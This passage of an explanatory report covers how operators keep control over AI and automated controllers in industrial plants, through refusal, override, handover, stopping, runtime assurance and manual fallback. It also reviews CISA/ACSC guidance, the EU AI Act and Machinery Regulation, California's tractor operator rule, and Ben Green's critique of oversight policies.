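A rule that starts a spare pump may be easier to check than a language model, but an operator needs a way to respond when either is wrong. What people usually call an off switch is in practice four separate powers, and a site may have some without the others.

| Power | What the operator does | What runs the process afterwards |
|---|---|---|
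| Refusing | Rejects one proposed action | The same controller, with its old settings |
| Overriding | Replaces the controller's setting with another | The same controller, working around the new setting |
| Handing over | Disconnects the controller | A simpler controller, or a person |
| Stopping | Shuts the process down | Nothing |

An operator can refuse a controller's proposed action only if the controller waits for an answer. The controller may also undo an override. If an operator opens a valve to 60%, the program may move it back to 40% when it recalculates five minutes later, unless the designers made the operator's setting hold until someone releases it.

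An AI controller needs a fallback to hand over to. Google's data centres can revert to their conventional rules, but at Yokkaichi operators would have to go back to adjusting the AI's two valves by hand.

### Why stopping can do harm

Stopping a packaging line leaves a few boxes half full. Stopping the fans in a closed poultry barn on a hot day can kill the birds within hours, and stopping them in a coal mine can let methane build up. Disconnecting a generator from a power grid leaves the others to carry more load, and a grid that has shut down completely needs a source of power to restart. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may protect its passenger from one danger but expose them to another.

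Engineers therefore choose a safe position for each actuator in advance. If the power fails, a spring closes a burner's gas valve and usually opens a reactor's cooling water valve. Some equipment has no position that is always safe. A greenhouse vent that springs open protects the crop from heat in July but lets in frost in January.

Where stopping is dangerous or expensive, designers look for a holding state in which the process can stay while people find out what is wrong. For example, operators can hold a distillation column by cutting off the feed and returning all the condensed product to the column, which stays hot without producing anything. But the column still needs steam and cooling water, so this is safe only while both last.

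### Safety layers and runtime assurance

An independent safety layer usually interrupts production when it acts, so designers may add a milder safeguard that acts sooner. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one brings the process near a limit, and the process keeps running.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers often can't prove that complex software will always behave well, but they may be able to prove it for a small controller. They can then let the complex software run as long as the small controller could still recover from its actions. A monitor compares the state of the process with the limit of what the small controller can recover from, and a switch changes controllers when the process reaches that limit.

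The boundary has to leave room for the delay in responding:

d = r × (t_check + t_act)

Here r is the fastest rate at which the process can approach the limit, t_check is the time between checks and t_act is the time the equipment takes to work. Suppose the water in the tank from the earlier examples can rise 4 cm a minute, and every valve takes two minutes to work. A safety layer that measures the level continuously must act at least 8 cm below the limit. If the monitor checks every half minute, the simple controller needs another 10 cm, so it must take over 18 cm below the limit. The normal level is 20 cm below the limit, which leaves the complex controller 2 cm to work with. If the valves work in half a minute, the takeover point moves to 6 cm below the limit and the complex controller has 14 cm, so faster valves give an AI system a wider range to work in at the same level of safety.

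Monitoring the state of the process also catches errors that a check on each action can miss. In the earlier example of a draining tank, three changes passed the screen because none would empty the tank within six hours. A monitor set to switch controllers when the tank was 25% full would have done so about three hours after the last change, with about four hours of water left.

The arrangement depends on several conditions:

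- The simple controller must be able to recover from any state in which it might take over.
- The monitor needs its own sensor, separate from the AI's.
- The new controller should start from the valves' current positions, so that the change doesn't itself disturb the process.
- It should keep control for a minimum time, or the two controllers may keep swapping.

Someone also has to know where the boundary lies. Engineers can calculate it for a tank, but it is much harder to define for a building, as the managers in the Trane experiment found.

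### How much safety standards rely on an operator

Process-safety engineers put a number on their reliance on people. They estimate how often a dangerous event would start, then multiply by the chance that each independent protection fails:

accident rate = starting rate × p₁ × p₂ × …

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, engineers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from any protection that runs through the ordinary control system. Most alarms run through that system, so engineers commonly assume that an operator who answers one will fail to prevent the accident at least one time in ten. They assume a rate as low as one in ten only if the operator has enough time, a clear procedure and an alarm that doesn't depend on whatever went wrong.

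Suppose a level controller fails once in 10 years and the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years. The overflow rate then has to fall by a factor of 1,000. An operator responding to an alarm can supply a factor of 10, so equipment has to supply the remaining factor of 100. If the alarm uses the same sensor as the failed controller, the operator's response doesn't count, and equipment has to supply the full factor of 1,000.

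The one-in-ten chance that an operator fails to respond to an alarm is a cautious planning figure rather than a measured rate. A skilled operator with half an hour to answer a single clear alarm may do much better, and one in an alarm flood may do worse. The figure is 100 times the failure rate that CGI quoted for people at the Maeslant barrier, which was one in 1,000 decisions. At that one-in-ten rate, adding an alarm for a new hazard reduces the risk by a factor of 10 at most. Sending a second alarm to the same person doesn't raise the factor to 100, because an operator who is too busy to answer one will probably miss the other.

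An AI adviser may help the operator find the fault sooner, but that doesn't automatically justify more credit. If the adviser reads the same sensors and runs on the same network, it can fail along with them.

### Running a plant by hand

Manual fallback requires equipment that people can reach and move, readings that don't pass through the failed system, and enough staff. Suppose an automatic system adjusts 60 valves every 10 minutes, and a person needs five minutes to walk to a valve and set it. One person can set two valves in 10 minutes, so the plant would need 30 people. If it slows production until each valve needs adjusting only once an hour, five people are enough. Manual operation therefore often means running at reduced capacity, as when British air traffic control restricted flights while staff entered flight plans by hand.

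A company that reduced its shifts after installing an AI supervisor has to test the fallback with the staff who remain, preferably at night. The test can show how long the first manual action takes, whether a valve that nobody has touched for years still turns, and whether operators still have skills that fade without use. CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

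### Official guidance from 2025 and 2026

That suggestion comes from guidance on AI in operational technology that the two agencies and partners in several countries published on 3 December 2025. Under the guidance, owners should consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. If they install AI, they should limit its active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They should also set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

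The agencies don't prohibit AI from acting alone, but they warn more strictly against letting language models make safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false information.

The guidance also recommends pushing data from the control network to the AI system without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no ready-made path to the plant. Without a path back, the AI can't change setpoints, so this arrangement suits systems that only advise. An owner who wants the AI to act has to open a connection, and should weigh the added exposure against the benefit.

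Under the recommendations, owners should ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud, and negotiate contracts that let the operator disable AI features. Suppliers should say which AI models a product contains and where they run, and warn customers if they discover that the AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately. These terms would help reduce the dependence on manufacturers described earlier, though a small water company may lack the bargaining power to get them.

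The guidance is voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury calls it a useful roadmap but says it leaves practical questions open, including how to divide liability. Pillsbury also thinks regulators may come to expect operators to keep a way of running without AI.

In late April 2026, CISA and four partner agencies issued further guidance asking owners to assume that attackers are already inside their networks (CSO Online, *Dismantle implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators*, 2026). Under this "zero trust" approach, a system checks the identity, context and risk behind every access request, wherever on the network it comes from. That should make it harder for attackers to issue commands through a stolen account or a compromised AI system. The checks could also delay an operator in an emergency, so plants need a rehearsed way to reach the controls when the login system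 is down.

### European law

The binding rules differ in what they regulate and when they apply.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's operator rule | Someone at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment | Already in force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A supervisory function on autonomous mobile machines | 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Human oversight of high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 |
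| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Protection consistent with the AI Act's | By 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 14 doesn't require a simpler controller that can take over, though Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way of making a system robust. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

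The Act's critical-infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties and changed the definition of a safety component.

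AI that a company uses only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance, no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a waterworks might use a program to choose pump settings that save electricity. The program's supplier can argue that it falls outside the category if separate equipment keeps the pressure safe whatever the program does, but the argument is much weaker if a bad setting could burst a main. This gives companies a welcome reason to install independent safety layers, but it could also leave many AI supervisors outside Article 14.

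The Act also leaves a gap for existing systems. It will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Industrial controllers often stay in service for decades, so the exemption could last a long time.

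The Machinery Regulation has more specific rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines. A machine must send its supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its movement and surroundings, and must warn of danger. The supervisor may start it, stop it or send it to a safe position remotely, but only while they can see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is not active.

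The European Commission has yet to adopt the rules that will introduce the regulation's AI requirements. The effectiveness of those requirements will depend on what the rules contain, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks.

### California's operator rule

California's workplace safety code requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may be elsewhere on the machine only if they are within 10 feet of the controls, the machine is moving at no more than 2 mph, and they have a clear view of the path and of anyone nearby (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The rule was written in the 1970s to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving tractors.

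The speed limit makes sense when an operator has to stop the machine. At 2 mph, it travels about 1.8 metres in the two seconds that someone beside the controls might need to react. A driverless tractor at 5 mph travels about 22 metres if a remote supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice a person in its path and respond. Remote supervision therefore can't replace sensors on the tractor that detect people and stop it automatically.

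Growers and manufacturers have tried to change the rule since 2019. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected a petition that year, and in 2022 it rejected another from Monarch Tractor, a maker of electric tractors. Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied* reports that the second failed by one vote. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the rule, has since clarified that driverless tractors may work where no employees are in the danger zone, which in practice mostly means empty fields.

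An advisory committee found almost no injury data for autonomous tractors anywhere, because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, staff then proposed four options:

- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people.
- Require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing.
- Approve each type of machine before sale, and require reports of accidents and near misses.
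- Take no new action.

Farm groups object that the rule applies only to agriculture, while similar machines already work in parks and on roadsides without a rider. They also argue that keeping people on tractors exposes them to rollovers and pesticides. Labour representatives want better data and clear safeguards before driverless machines work near people.

Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers told The Mendocino Voice that the process had reached an impasse because unions wanted data from California farms and the law prevented anyone from collecting it. He was largely right, although companies can apply for an experimental exemption. Monarch obtained one, and the board planned to learn from that trial, but the company laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Relying on one start-up for the evidence was a poor plan. Recording in accident reports whether a tractor was driverless would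 cost little, and other states could do it too.

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board had not formally proposed a new rule by the end of August 2026. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists an online meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026.

California's rule is easier to enforce than the European one because an inspector can see whether someone is at the controls. But a tired operator on a self-steering tractor can satisfy it and still notice nothing. The European rule concerns what the supervisor can see and do, which is closer to what effective oversight requires, but an inspector would have to test for compliance.

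### Does requiring oversight make systems safer?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight they require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies therefore offer false reassurance, which helps governments justify flawed systems and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the staff who use them. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review their case before the system goes into use.

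Green was writing about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where people may never agree on what the right answer was. Industrial oversight is easier to test, because a simulator session can show whether operators open the relief valve in time, and a company can repeat it with another shift. Green's argument about blame applies more directly to industry. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that humans are responsible for functional safety, which is true of the engineers and managers who design and pay for a system, but a company could also use that sentence to blame the operator who happened to be on duty.

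Trained staff, local controls and regular drills cost money every year, and their benefit is invisible until something fails, so companies may cut them unless the law requires them. A legal duty to give supervisors authority means that someone like the Yokkaichi operators shouldn't have to phone a colleague before stopping the AI. The European machinery rule goes further, because if a machine can't run without supervision, a company that understaffs it loses production.

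Green's objection applies most strongly to rules that only require a company to name a responsible person, and less to rules that require working equipment, enough staff and evidence from drills. The main test is whether a regulator accepts human oversight as a reason to approve a controller that would otherwise be too dangerous. Process-safety practice handles this well by crediting the operator with at most a tenfold reduction in risk and requiring equipment to provide the rest. Regulators could treat people who supervise AI controllers the same way, and give even that credit only after they have shown in drills that they can do the job.

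This alone would not protect operators from unfair blame. Investigators could help by calculating the time budget after every serious incident, which would show whether anyone in the operator's place could have acted in time.
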